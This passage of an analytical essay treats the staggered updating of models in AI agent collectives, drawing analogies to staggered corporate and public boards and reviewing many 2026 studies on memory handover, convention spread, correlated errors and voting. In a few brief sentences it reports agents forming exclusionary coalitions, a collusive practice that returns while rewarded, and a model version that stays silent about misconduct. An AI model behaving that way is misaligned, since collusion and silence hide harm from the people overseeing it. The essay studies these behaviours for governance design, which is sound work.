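Staggered seats work in almost the same way on public bodies as on company boards. They delay a new majority only if those seeking control can neither dismiss sitting members nor add seats, as the takeover data clearly show. Members of public commissions lost their protection against dismissal when the Supreme Court let presidents remove them. Supreme Court justices still have that protection, but Congress can enlarge the Court by an ordinary law. Four new seats would turn a minority of three into a majority of seven out of thirteen, even if every sitting justice had a fixed term.

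The argument about hidden long-term work also applies fairly well to public bodies. A central bank fighting inflation, like a company in the middle of a research project, has to wait a long time for results. An agency whose results are visible within months has a weaker claim to the same protection.

The estimates of cost for companies do not carry over to public agencies. A company's buyer has to pay more than the market price, which is some evidence that it expects to run the company better. A president pays nothing for control of an agency, and may want to use it to favour friends or punish enemies. Blocking a president may therefore prevent harm more often than blocking a buyer does. On the other hand, unhappy shareholders can sell and a badly run company loses customers to its competitors, whereas citizens cannot switch to another electoral commission and have to put up with poor members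 until their terms end.

Company studies also provide little evidence on whether experience passes from old directors to new ones, because the two usually serve together at companies without staggered boards too. Airgas is one limited example of it happening. Three people joined the board as a buyer's candidates, studied the company from inside alongside seven directors who already knew it, and within a few months opposed the buyer's offer. If shareholders had elected a full slate of nine that September, the buyer's candidates could have withdrawn the poison pill at their first meeting, when the offer was still $65.50 a share.

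## Updating the models in an AI collective a few at a time

When Airgas's shareholders elected three new directors, each brought different judgment and had no memory of earlier board meetings. The operator of an AI collective can change a member's judgment and memory separately, so one has to decide which of these changes counts as replacing a member before asking whether to stagger updates.

### What counts as a new member

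Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, divide an agent into its model, its external state (a persona, memories and standing rules) and the protocol that sets its tasks. They changed only the model, giving three models with published weights (Gemma, DeepSeek and GLM) the same description of a rule-abiding office assistant and the same three memories of refusing to cut corners. Each model then worked through 96 versions of workplace dilemmas from 12 regulated fields, and in each one somebody challenged its first answer.

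Gemma's final choice followed the rules in 97.1 per cent of runs, DeepSeek's in 94.5 per cent and GLM's in 93.8 per cent. Running the same model a second time changed its result by less than one point, so by this measure GLM and DeepSeek were interchangeable. Replacing Gemma with GLM, however, would roughly double the rate of violations, from 2.9 to 6.2 per cent. Every agent firmly promised to follow the rules when Kang and colleagues asked beforehand, so an operator who only interviewed the new agent would have noticed no change. The persona and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points and had no clear effect on the other two models.

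These differences are small and come from one kind of task, and the researchers wrote the memories instead of letting the agents build them up. Still, members given the same files did not always behave the same way. Memory also matters. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) reports swaps between twenty pairs of agents in a simulated society. Giving an agent another's memory changed its behaviour slightly more than giving it the other's persona.

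Measuring overlap takes only one figure for a human board, but at least two for an AI collective. If an operator updates two of eight agents and copies their memories across, 75 per cent of the agents still run the same version, but 100 per cent keep their memory. The update schedule determines the first figure, while the second depends on whether the operator copies memories at each handover.

### Handing over a seat

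Suppose eight agents running version A handle a company's purchasing, and the operator replaces them with version B agents one at a time. The operator first has to decide how much of each old agent's memory its replacement should inherit.

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, studied single agents whose model changed partway through a series of shopping, travel-planning or web-search tasks. A model that received its predecessor's full history tended to adopt its habits, such as how detailed its search queries were and how often it mentioned the budget. This generally helped weak successors and hurt strong ones. When a large model took over from a small one of the same family, it completed 23.7 per cent of the remaining tasks with the full history and 29.9 per cent with a summary, and it would have done better still with a history of its own. When the small model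 took over from the large one, it completed 28.6 per cent with the full history but only 14.7 per cent with a summary.

A full handover keeps the seat's habits, which may hold the new model back, since operators usually update to a stronger version. A summary drops some of those habits but can also drop facts. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested two small models that stored invented histories and answered questions about them. When the memory was a set of facts in a fixed format, it hardly mattered which model had written it. With freely written notes, accuracy rose by 9.9 points when the models swapped in one direction and fell by 13.3 in the other. Rewriting inherited notes without the original record never brought the new model to 90 per cent of the accuracy it reached with its own notes. With the record, repairing the notes succeeded in 34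 of 48 cases in one direction.

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), all six models lost knowledge when one agent handed over to the next, but a note by an agent that could read the original record recovered most of it. Operators therefore have good reason to keep that record, even if newcomers normally see only a summary.

The agents that stay can fill some of the gaps. When the first B arrives in the purchasing collective, seven colleagues still run version A and can warn it that a certain supplier delivers late. Unlike a new member of a human board, it can also ask running copies of its predecessor how they would handle a case that has never come up. The last agent to be updated has no version A colleagues left to consult.

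The newcomer stores what it learns this way in its memory, and its weights don't change, so the lesson lasts only as long as the operator keeps that memory. *Governance by Design* (2026), an untested proposal for very large societies of agents, recommends teaching newcomers the shared norms before they join, because a society may drift from its founding values as operators retrain and replace its agents.

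Software also lets an operator try out a successor while the predecessor is still doing the job. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated robot with replaceable skill modules. One system installed every new version immediately. The other first checked whether the version was compatible with the robot's software, stayed within its safety rules, behaved acceptably and left the robot able to recover from failure. It ran the version in isolation, then in a "shadow" trial alongside the working version, before putting it in control.

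With immediate installation, the robot had completed 72.9 per cent of its tasks after six rounds of upgrades, but the rate of unsafe activations had risen to 60 per cent. With screening, it completed 67.4 per cent and had no unsafe activations. About 40 per cent of the faults in new versions showed up only in the shadow trial. When a version went wrong after installation, returning to the old one worked about four times in five.

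These figures come from a robot's skills rather than members of a collective, so they are weak evidence of how agents would get along. The method still suits a staggered update because the operator can watch one B among seven As before replacing the other As. The trial may miss problems that arise only when several Bs work together.

### When a provider retires a model

An operator can return to an old version only while it is still available. Many operators rent their models from a provider, and Goyal and Ray list the retirement of older models among the ordinary reasons for a change. When a provider stops serving a version, every seat held by an agent running it becomes vacant at once, even if the operator started those agents on different dates.

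All instances of a version therefore share its expiry date. Eight agents that started on version A in eight different months have terms that end together, and an agent that starts a month before the retirement date in effect fills the last month of an existing term. To stagger these terms, the operator has to run several versions with different retirement dates. If a collective divides its seats equally among k versions, retiring one leaves 1 − 1/k of the members in place, so four versions guarantee an overlap of 75 per cent unless a provider retires two of them together.

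Advance notice lets an operator make the change gradually. With 60 days' notice and a week between updates, an operator could replace eight agents one at a time. A collective of forty would have to replace five a week, which leaves less time to check whether each new agent works well with the rest.

An operator with its own copy of the weights can avoid the provider's retirement deadline by continuing to run the old version. Without a copy, the operator can keep to a staggered schedule only as long as the provider is willing to serve the model, much as a commissioner can now finish a term only if the president allows it.

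### Which model's habits prevail

During a staggered update, old and new versions work together, and either may change the other's habits. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied mixed groups with a naming game, in which agents repeatedly choose labels for the same thing. Each group had 24 agents, eight from each of three models. Each agent's memory held the last 20 labels it had heard. At the start, the researchers filled the agents' memories with a meaningless five-letter string, a different one for each model.

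In each interaction, the program picked two agents at random. One looked at its memory and gave a label, and the other added that label to its memory and dropped the oldest one. Almost every group ended up with a single label, although the instructions did not mention agreement or any reward for it.

Minegishi and colleagues ran 108 trials for each of seven model families, including GPT-5, Claude 5 and Gemini. In every family, the strongest model's label won most often and the weakest model's least often. In six of the families, the models differed in size. The Gemini models were three generations of the same product line, the comparison closest to an ordinary update, and the newest generation's label won most often.

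In groups of 12 larger and 12 smaller agents, the larger model's label won between 67 and 83 per cent of trials in the four families tested. When three models of about the same size from different families were tested, their labels won 39, 36 and 25 per cent of trials, not far from the one-third expected by chance. No label was better than another, so the larger models did not win by choosing better labels.

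The proposed explanation is that stronger models follow the majority of their own memory more consistently. With two labels, let m be the share of an agent's memory that one label fills. The chance that the agent gives that label is roughly

m + w × m(1 − m)(2m − 1)

where w is the model's weight in the group, which the researchers call its assertion strength. (It has nothing to do with the trained weights inside the model.) If w is zero, an agent whose memory is 60 per cent one label gives that label 60 per cent of the time. The smallest Gemma model had a w of 2.52 and would give it 72 per cent of the time. The largest had 3.44 and would give it 77 per cent of the time. An agent with a high w therefore keeps repeating its original label after it has begun to hear others, and its colleagues' memories fill up with that label.

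For the group as a whole, Minegishi and colleagues multiply each label's share by the w of the model that introduced it. A label's share grows if the result is above the group's average. In the three families with published weights, models with a higher w won more often. But they estimated w from the same trials, so the match shows that the account is consistent but not that it can predict new results. The account also works badly for the 7 to 9 per cent of trials that the smallest model won. It leaves out that larger agents also start to promote the small model's label once they adopt it.

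### Entering one at a time

Stronger newcomers may therefore lead the agents that stay to adopt their practices. If an operator updates only half of a collective to keep its practices stable, the updated half could still soon set the practices for everyone. But this experiment did not test gradual entry, because its groups began with equal numbers of each model.

The weighting account does imply an answer. Suppose newcomers make up a share s of the group and bring their own label, while everyone else uses the old one. The new label grows only if

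s > w(old) / [w(old) + w(new)]

The table applies this to a group of 24, using the measured values of w.

| Update | w of old model | w of new model | Share newcomers need | Agents out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, smallest to largest | 2.52 | 3.44 | 42% | 11 |
| Qwen 3.5, middle to largest | 1.55 | 2.91 | 35% | 9 |
| Qwen 2.5, smallest to largest | 0.80 | 3.01 | 21% | 6 |
| Qwen 3.5, smallest to largest | 0.22 | 2.91 | 7% | 2 |

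On these figures, a single newcomer would usually give up its label and adopt the group's. It would then promote the old convention more consistently than its predecessor had. If the operator waits for each newcomer to settle before adding another, the old convention could survive until every seat runs the new version. A reasonable minimum wait is about 20 rounds, which is how long an agent needs to replace everything in its memory. A round is long enough for each agent to listen about once. If the operator updates half the seats together, the newcomers' label would be above the threshold in all four cases.

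The thresholds are rough. Under the equation, the larger model's label always wins when the numbers are equal, but that label lost between 17 and 33 per cent of the two-model trials. A lone newcomer could also convert a group by chance. The last row suggests that adding newcomers one at a time gives little protection when the new version is far stronger than the old. A newcomer that inherits its predecessor's memory starts with the old label, so it may have no rival convention to spread.

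Adding new models slowly preserves bad conventions as well as good ones. If version B has a better way of recording orders, the existing models may never adopt it when the operator adds only one B at a time.

### Stubborn minorities and networks

Some newcomers may not adapt at all. In earlier naming-game experiments, small minorities of agents that never changed their label overturned conventions the rest of the group had settled on. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) defends these results against critics who suspected that the models had recognised the game from their training data and were reproducing its usual outcome. It argues that a group doing this would have kept its convention when the minority challenged it.

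A new version with a strong built-in preference could act like such a minority. Flint Ashery and colleagues also found that groups could favour one label even when agents tested alone had no preference. Groups running one Llama model abandoned an established convention for another without any stubborn agents present. An inherited practice might therefore survive the first few updates and then collapse once most seats run the new version, even though tests of a single new agent had found no problem.

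Most of these experiments let any agent meet any other. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, instead gave each of 16 agents three fixed neighbours and ran 432 games on eight networks. A longer memory slowed the group down in decentralised networks with short paths between agents. In networks with tight clusters, it helped the group settle sooner, but usually on several local conventions instead of one. Agents that linked different clusters coordinated less successfully than those inside them. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) also identifies the pattern of contacts as a key factor in a group's vulnerability to attack.

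This gives an operator some reason to consider which seats to update first. A newcomer inside a cluster mostly encounters one convention and should learn it quickly, while a newcomer that links two clusters has to handle two conventions. It seems sensible to update the linking seats last so that experienced agents stay in them longest, though Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did not replace any agents and so did not test this.

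### Rules that depend on memory

Agents can also develop rules more demanding than a shared label. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) made coding agents share one machine for running and testing their programs. Each agent had its own tasks, deadlines and credits. The agents bid for time, could bargain in private messages, and then voted on who should go first and for how long.

Across more than 1,500 records of agents' work from eight models, Kumar and colleagues found agents returning favours, citing precedents and agreeing to take turns without being told to. Some gave up a better place in the queue to keep a promise. One wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". Others formed coalitions that shut out agents with equally good claims.

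These rules lasted from one task to the next only if the agents kept their memories. They appeared mainly in recent frontier models, while older and lighter models relied on simple conventions such as letting the shortest job go first. If an operator updates the model in one seat and erases its memory, a colleague that is owed a favour will still expect it, but the new agent will have no record of it. Replacing a frontier model with a cheaper one could end the arrangement even if the memory survives, because the new model may not keep such bargains.

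Erasing the memory of a harmful practice can be useful, but it may not be enough. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) found that a replacement agent did not pick up a bad shared practice through talk alone, but that the practice returned while the reward for it lasted.

### Choosing who joins

The evidence so far suggests that newcomers and existing agents adapt to each other, but *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of this in a much larger and less controlled setting. It analysed about 377,000 posts by 46,000 agents over 18 weeks in 42 forums on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Posts within many of the specialised forums became more alike, and the forums' vocabularies grew further apart.

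Newcomers already resembled the forum they joined, and long-standing members did not become more like one another. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical in meaning, newcomers' first posts scored 0.47 against the forum they chose and 0.34 against another forum picked at random. Agents whose posts fitted in stayed slightly longer, an average of 3.7 weeks compared with 3.4. Forums with more turnover converged less.

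Moltbook's agents apparently had no lasting memory, so they had little means of adapting. The study is also observational, and Li and colleagues could not see the instructions that operators gave their agents, which may explain much of the sorting. Still, the study suggests that where agents keep little memory, the choice of newcomers matters more than anything the others can teach them. An operator could preserve a collective's character by admitting only versions that already behave like the current members, but in March's model, newcomers who agree with everyone add little knowledge.

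### The nearest thing to a test

No published experiment seems to have compared updating a collective's models a few at a time with updating them all at once. The closest is *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026), in which twelve agents played a game much like Duffy and Lafky's. Each agent could contribute up to 10 tokens to a group fund, which grew by 60 per cent before the group's members shared it equally.

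After 10 or 20 rounds, the researchers replaced four of the twelve agents with new ones that considered half the usual contribution appropriate. Two thirds of the members stayed, about the same share as the US senators who are not up for election in a given cycle. Contributions dropped at once. Over the next five rounds, the newcomers moved towards the group's norm. When the replacement came after 20 rounds, the difference between old and new members had almost disappeared by the end, but when it came after 10, some of it remained. Groups whose members could discuss their contributions recovered best.

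This fits the ideas that a majority of continuing members can teach a practice to newcomers and that a well-established practice is easier to pass on. It suggests leaving a new collective alone for a while before its first update. But Muralidharan and colleagues changed the agents' instructions and expectations, not their model version, and used small or older models. They also always replaced four agents together, so the experiment cannot show whether replacing them one at a time would have caused less disruption, or whether the norm would have survived replacing all twelve.

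A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could let a collective settle on a practice, then update every seat to the same new version, either one at a time or all on the same day. They would need to test each schedule both with and without newcomers inheriting their predecessors' memories. If inherited memory alone preserved the practice after a simultaneous update, an operator would have much less reason to stagger updates.

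## When the members are copies of one model

The result of such a test would probably depend on how much the agents differ. Replacing one of nine people on a board shifts the balance of opinion a little, because they rarely agree about everything. But instances of one model version may give the same answer nearly every time, and it is then doubtful whether a collective of nine has nine members in any useful sense.

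Statisticians can put a number on this. Suppose n members each estimate something, their errors are equally large on average, and every pair of errors has correlation r. Averaging their estimates then reduces random error only as much as averaging the estimates of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent members would. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, takes this formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. If r is 0, nine members count as nine, and if r is 1 they count as one. With r = 0.8 they count as 9/7.4, or about 1.2. Running more copies hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 in this case. For majority votes the formula is only a rough guide.

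### Nine seats, updated one at a time

Suppose nine agents choose between A and B by majority vote. An agent running the old version favours A with probability 0.8, and one running the new version favours A with probability 0.2. The table shows the chance that A wins as the operator updates the seats one at a time. In the middle column, copies of the same version answer alike on nine questions out of ten and judge independently on the rest, so their votes have a correlation of 0.9.

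| Seats updated | Members judge independently | Copies correlate at 0.9 | Copies always answer alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

With independent members, no single update lowers the chance of A by more than 0.22. With identical copies, the first four updates change nothing and the fifth lowers it by 0.6. Staggering therefore delays the change for the copies but doesn't smooth it. Updating all nine agents together on the date of the fifth update would have had the same effect on the outcome of votes.

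The delay is still useful because copies answer alike, so the first newcomer's votes show how the whole collective will vote later. If it dissents on 12 of the first 100 decisions, the operator can expect about 12 in every 100 decisions to change at the fifth update, and has until then to examine them. But the operator should ask the newcomer each question several times. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), which compared successive OpenAI models by asking 900 questions 50 times each, warns that a single changed answer may be sampling noise.

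The sudden jump also comes from majority voting. If the nine agents divide the work and each decides its own cases, updating four seats gives the new version four ninths of the cases. The share decided in favour of A then falls by about 0.07 at each update, whether or not copies agree. A team of purchasing agents that each handle separate suppliers could therefore change gradually, while the same agents voting together on every purchase would change all at once.

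With a higher voting threshold, such as seven votes of nine, neither version can pass a decision alone between the third update and the sixth. This protects against a bad new version but could also block necessary decisions. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), based on votes by 28 models in four tasks, finds that correlated errors can change which threshold is best.

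### How alike the models are

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, come closest to measuring copies directly. They gave 15 fairly small models 529 questions requiring a rough numerical estimate and collected about 2.5 million answers. Across the questions, the errors in two answers had a correlation of 0.906 when both came from one model and 0.591 when they came from different models. By the formula, thirty copies count as 1.10 members and thirty answers from different models as 1.65.

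The copies' answers to any one question varied randomly around the same mistake. Averaging removes only the random variation, so the error of a team of thirty copies was typically just 1.7 per cent lower than a single agent's. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the team's error would have been between 74 and 79 per cent lower.

Discussion did not help much either. When copies saw one another's answers and revised their own, the spread of answers within teams of five fell by 93 per cent, but the shared error stayed the same. Agreement among nine copies after a debate is therefore weak evidence that they are right. These models ran with extended reasoning switched off, and larger ones might do better.

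Different models also share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Pairs agreed on wrong answers more often when they shared a developer or an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different developers. If that pattern continues, models will make more similar mistakes as they improve.

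*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested probability forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, older models from three developers, on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, so the three together count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. Excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

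Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison may exaggerate the gap. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so two people who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Some of the correlation therefore comes from events that were hard for anyone to foresee. The human figures also come from other research, which may have measured errors differently.

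Kohli found lower correlations in a different task. Nine models from seven developers judged how one sentence relates to another in 1,000 pairs, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The mean correlation was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent models. Together they were right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9 per cent of the time. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports a larger test of the same kind, in which 32 models were equivalent to only about two independent ones.

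Two further studies treat models from the same family separately from models from different families. *SynthAVE* (2026) used language models to check product labels, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. The table shows the formula's result for each correlation.

| What the members did | Correlation of errors | Nine members count as |
|---|---|---|
| Rough estimates, copies of one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
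| Rough estimates, different models | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| Forecasts, three developers | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Sentence pairs, seven developers | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Product labels, same family | 0.53 | 1.7 |
| Product labels, different families | 0.34 | 2.4 |
| Questions about images, same family | 0.67 | 1.4 |
| Questions about images, different families | 0.53 | 1.7 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because some studies measured the size of errors and others measured only whether an answer was wrong. But in every row, nine seats would count as fewer than three independent members.

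### From one version to the next

How much changes at the fifth update depends on how often the old and new versions disagree. When they agree, it doesn't matter which has the majority. Few studies have directly measured error correlation between successive versions. In one extreme case reported by Kim and colleagues, two closely related models from Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 releases chose the same wrong answer on 97 per cent of the questions both missed.

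Other releases differ much more. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), models named one item from each of 96 categories, such as a language or a dance. The most common answers of two DeepSeek releases, v3-0324 and v3.2, differed in 40 categories. A collective that replaced one release with the other could change its preferred answer to about two fifths of such questions. Many of a collective's conventions, like these questions, have no right answer, and an update may disturb established practice most in those cases.

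Model updates can also change results on tasks where some answers are better than others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in models that grade essays, and every one made the grading noticeably harsher or more lenient. If a panel of nine copies used the median grade and its members were updated one at a time, it would switch from the old standard to the new one when the fifth copy was updated. Students who submitted similar essays a week apart could then get different grades.

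*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Switching from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7 per cent of the older model's correct judgments, while switching back lost 21.8 per cent of the newer model's. Returning to an old version may therefore restore a familiar practice but lose many improvements.

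### Whether memory and role pull copies apart

An operator can give nine copies different instructions and let each build up its own memory, which clearly changes how they come across. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a program given a post or comment picked the right author from 43 personas 32.6 per cent of the time, against 2.3 per cent by chance. It also did far better than chance when all the texts came from one model.

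An agent's memory can affect its behaviour about as much as its persona does. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* reports swaps between agents that all ran the same model. Giving an agent either the persona or the memory of a strongly authoritarian agent moved its scores on a set of personality tests about 60 per cent of the way towards the authoritarian agent's scores. When the researchers restarted an agent with another's memory and conversation history, it behaved like the other agent from its next turn.

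Giving copies of one model different roles seems to change their manner more than their decisions. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) compared characters built on one model and found that they gave much the same core advice, presented differently. In *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in simulated stories, a character named Isolde Varne puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. When her role called for forceful action, the model playing her switched to a more cautious choice, as it did without the role. Roles did change some decisions in that study, but the model's usual behaviour limited the change.

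The effective number depends on whether different roles lead copies to make different mistakes. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each member of a mixed team its own method for breaking down a problem, and error fell by about 5 per cent, but the result was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing several methods at once. Making the answers more random had almost no effect. Kohli rephrased the instructions for all nine models and found almost the same correlation, but asking them to reason step by step raised it.

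None of these experiments tested copies that had worked apart for months with different information. That experience could make more difference than a new persona. If one copy has read a supplier's accounts and another has handled its late deliveries, they judge from different evidence, so their errors should be less alike. An operator who copies every member's memories to all the others would lose this advantage.

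### What sameness is good for

High correlation among members helps a collective keep its practices, because a new copy needs little teaching. If an instance fails and the operator starts another of the same version, the replacement starts with every habit that comes from the weights, and the operator can copy the memory across too. A collective could replace all nine instances on one day, with no overlap, and carry on much as before.

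Staggering is hardly needed when one copy replaces another of the same version. It matters when the version changes, because the new members' weights then give them different habits. Replacing a member with an identical copy also has a drawback, since the copy brings none of the new ideas that made turnover useful in March's model of organizational learning.

Copies may also find it easier to keep a promise to each other. If the three commissioners in the earlier example were copies that always chose alike, either all would keep the promise and gain 1 point each, or all would break it and get nothing. Staggered terms could weaken this effect, since copies in different years of their terms face different situations and may choose differently.

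But the same reliability would preserve a bad arrangement. If a model version tends to stay silent about misconduct, a new copy will probably do the same, however often the operator replaces members.

Errors can persist in the same way. Suppose one version of a model wrongly rejects a certain kind of job application. Asking eight more copies would give the applicant almost no further chance, and replacing the copies one at a time with fresh ones would give none. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interviewed the quarter of applicants that their model ranked highest. When twenty employers used randomly chosen models, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the employers had ranked applicants independently.

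### One developer in every seat

If all of a collective's agents run one developer's models, the developer is in effect the only appointer, even when the seats are updated on different dates. The operator decides when to update each seat, but the developer decides what every candidate is like. Staggering therefore does not divide the appointments among several appointers, the way it divides them among successive presidents.

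The developer may not have to wait for the operator's schedule. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers can change a hosted model without changing the address customers use to reach it. An operator who has updated four of nine seats might believe that the other five still run the old version, when the provider has already altered it. If the provider changes all five on the same day, a majority of the seats changes at once, even though the operator scheduled no update.

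A fixed version from the provider, or the operator's own copy of the weights, would prevent such silent changes. Neither would help against a fault that the developer had built in, on purpose or by accident. Guarding against that requires filling some of the seats with members that do not come from that developer.

### Mixing developers

Suppose three developers supply three seats each, and each developer's copies always vote together. A majority needs two of the three groups. If the old models favour A with probability 0.8, independently of each other, A wins with probability 0.90. This falls to 0.70 when one group is updated to a version that favours A with probability 0.2, to 0.30 when the second is updated, and to 0.10 when the third is. The change is more gradual than with a single developer, and an unannounced update by one developer affects only three seats.

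If the three developers' models agreed perfectly, the jump would return. A would win with probability 0.8 until the second group changed, then with probability 0.2. Actual models fall between independence and perfect agreement, and the measured correlations suggest they are often far from independent.

Mixing different models does not seem to improve on the accuracy of the best one. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6 per cent lower than the average for teams made up of copies of one of the five. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of answers right, while the best model alone got 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 gave the right answer to 98.4 per cent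 of the questions, but a majority vote cannot pick out a right answer that only a few models give.

Models from different developers can still make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8 per cent of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers, and choosing the best model from each of the seven developers lowered the effective number to 1.93. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) finds that models from one developer agree about as closely as models from different ones. *SynthAVE* and *Hidden Clones*, however, found a clear advantage in combining models from different families, so the benefit seems to vary with the task.

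Operators could choose models by measuring how they differ. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much two models' answers shared patterns by using a text-compression program, which can store texts together in less space when they have patterns in common. To remove the effect of merely using the same characters, they compared the result with scrambled versions of the answers.

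Tieman and Markou found that pairs of models with less in common shared fewer wrong answers on ten tests. After adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the average rank correlation between difference and shared failure was a modest −0.22. Before those adjustments, the most different fifth of pairs had 48 per cent less shared failure than the most similar fifth. Tieman and Markou compared only pairs, and did not test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a whole collective more reliable.

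One reason models fail together is that developers may train them on much of the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how far one dataset can produce several accurate models that do not all fail on the same case. Some failures come from chance in training, and retraining can fix those. Others happen because the data contain no example of the case, so every model trained on the data may fail on it.

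For example, suppose one qualified applicant in a thousand has an unusual career, and the developers draw 1,000 examples at random. The chance that none of them shows such a career is 37 per cent. With 5,000 examples, it falls to 0.7 per cent. Training nine models on the same 1,000 examples leaves the chance at 37 per cent. The paper proves that, in the worst case, the extra data needed grows with the logarithm of how rare shared failure has to be. Its theorems concern simple yes-or-no classifiers, but the problem of missing examples applies to any model that learns from data.

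Engineers found a similar limit before language models existed. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) recounts how John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed in 1986 that separately written versions of a program failed together more often than independence would predict. Later theory attributed this to inputs that are hard for everyone. The paper adds a case in which two supposedly separate checks on a satellite catalogue used the same wrong table of codes, so they could not disagree. Somebody found the errors by checking the catalogue's own documentation.

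Mixing developers is still worth considering, mainly as a limit on the appointer. If no developer supplies more than four of the nine seats, none can control a majority through a silent update, a hidden fault or the retirement of a model. This protection holds even if the models' errors are correlated, as long as the developers do not all cause the same change at once. Mixing reduces accuracy somewhat if the other developers' models are weaker, and it loses some of the easy continuity that copies provide. The protection may also fade as the agents work together, since one model's conventions can spread through the group.
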